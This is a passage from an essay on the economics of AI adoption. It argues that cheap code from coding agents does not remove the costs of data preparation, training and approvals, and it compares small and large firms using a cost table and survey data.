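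But a skill removes only the need to write code. Somebody still has to find out about the four days, decide who calls the customer, keep the directions up to date and make sure that colleagues use them. In the example above, this work costs $20,000, the same as with free code. A general agent with good skills could therefore make custom tools unnecessary without speeding up the slowest part of adopting AI. The agent would also need permission to read the mailbox and the order records, and a large firm may take as long to approve that as it would for a home-made page.

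Evans says that big companies gave everyone Copilot, ChatGPT or Claude, and that a few people use it a lot, more use it a couple of times a week and many hardly use it at all. He thinks this is mostly because people struggle to see how a general tool applies to the tasks they have that week. An agent that can do far more than a chatbot won't solve that problem unless it also suggests what to use it for. A purpose-built page has an advantage because the sales staff only have to open it.

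### Small firms and large ones

Free code should help small firms more. A large firm can spread the cost of a program over many employees, while training and redesign grow roughly with the number of people whose work changes. Suppose the distributor with 5,000 employees has to spend ten times as much as the wholesaler on code for its own email reader, and the same amount per employee on everything else:

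| | Wholesaler (80 employees) | Distributor (5,000 employees) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Data, procedures and training | $20,000 | $1,250,000 |
| Total per employee | $375 | $270 |
| Total per employee with free code | $250 | $250 |

The distributor starts with a 28 percent cost advantage and loses all of it once code is free. If the cost of code had been holding small firms back, the gap in AI use between small and large firms should be closing.

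The gap between large and smaller organisations is widening in McKinsey's data. The share of respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue who reported scaling AI agents rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent. The smaller organisations include companies many times the wholesaler's size, and the survey closed in June, before the latest coding agents came out. Even so, the result suggests that something other than the price of code is holding smaller firms back.

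A shortage of skills is the barrier that custom tools are most likely to ease. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* reports a survey of 1,320 British micro and small businesses, in which 21 percent used AI regularly and 6 percent had embedded it in daily work across the business. Cost, skills and trust held the others back. According to Euronews (2026), a lack of technical expertise stood out among the reasons medium and large European firms gave Eurostat for not using AI. Coding agents should relieve part of that shortage, but firms would still need people who can tell whether the result is right.

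Small firms also have fewer systems to connect. The Brussels Times' *Large firms dominate EU e-business adoption, leaving small ones far behind* reports that in 2025, 41 percent of small EU firms and 89 percent of large ones used enterprise resource planning software, which combines functions such as accounts, stock and orders. For software that analyses business data, the shares were 11 and 69 percent. A small firm without such systems needs less connecting code and fewer approvals, but its records are more likely to be in spreadsheets, inboxes and people's heads. Someone has to organise those records before a model can use them reliably, so the firm spends part of what it saves on code on preparing its data.

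Large firms, by contrast, have the data, the programmers and often the rules for using AI. The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) found that 56 percent of large businesses have a formal written AI policy. Getting several departments to change how they work costs these firms more than the code does, and cheaper code barely reduces that cost.

Lichtenberg reports that more than half of US establishments with over 250 employees expect to be using AI within six months, while growth in adoption has slowed among those with fewer than 10. By the arithmetic above, these smallest establishments should gain the most from free code, because they have the least software to connect and the fewest people to persuade.
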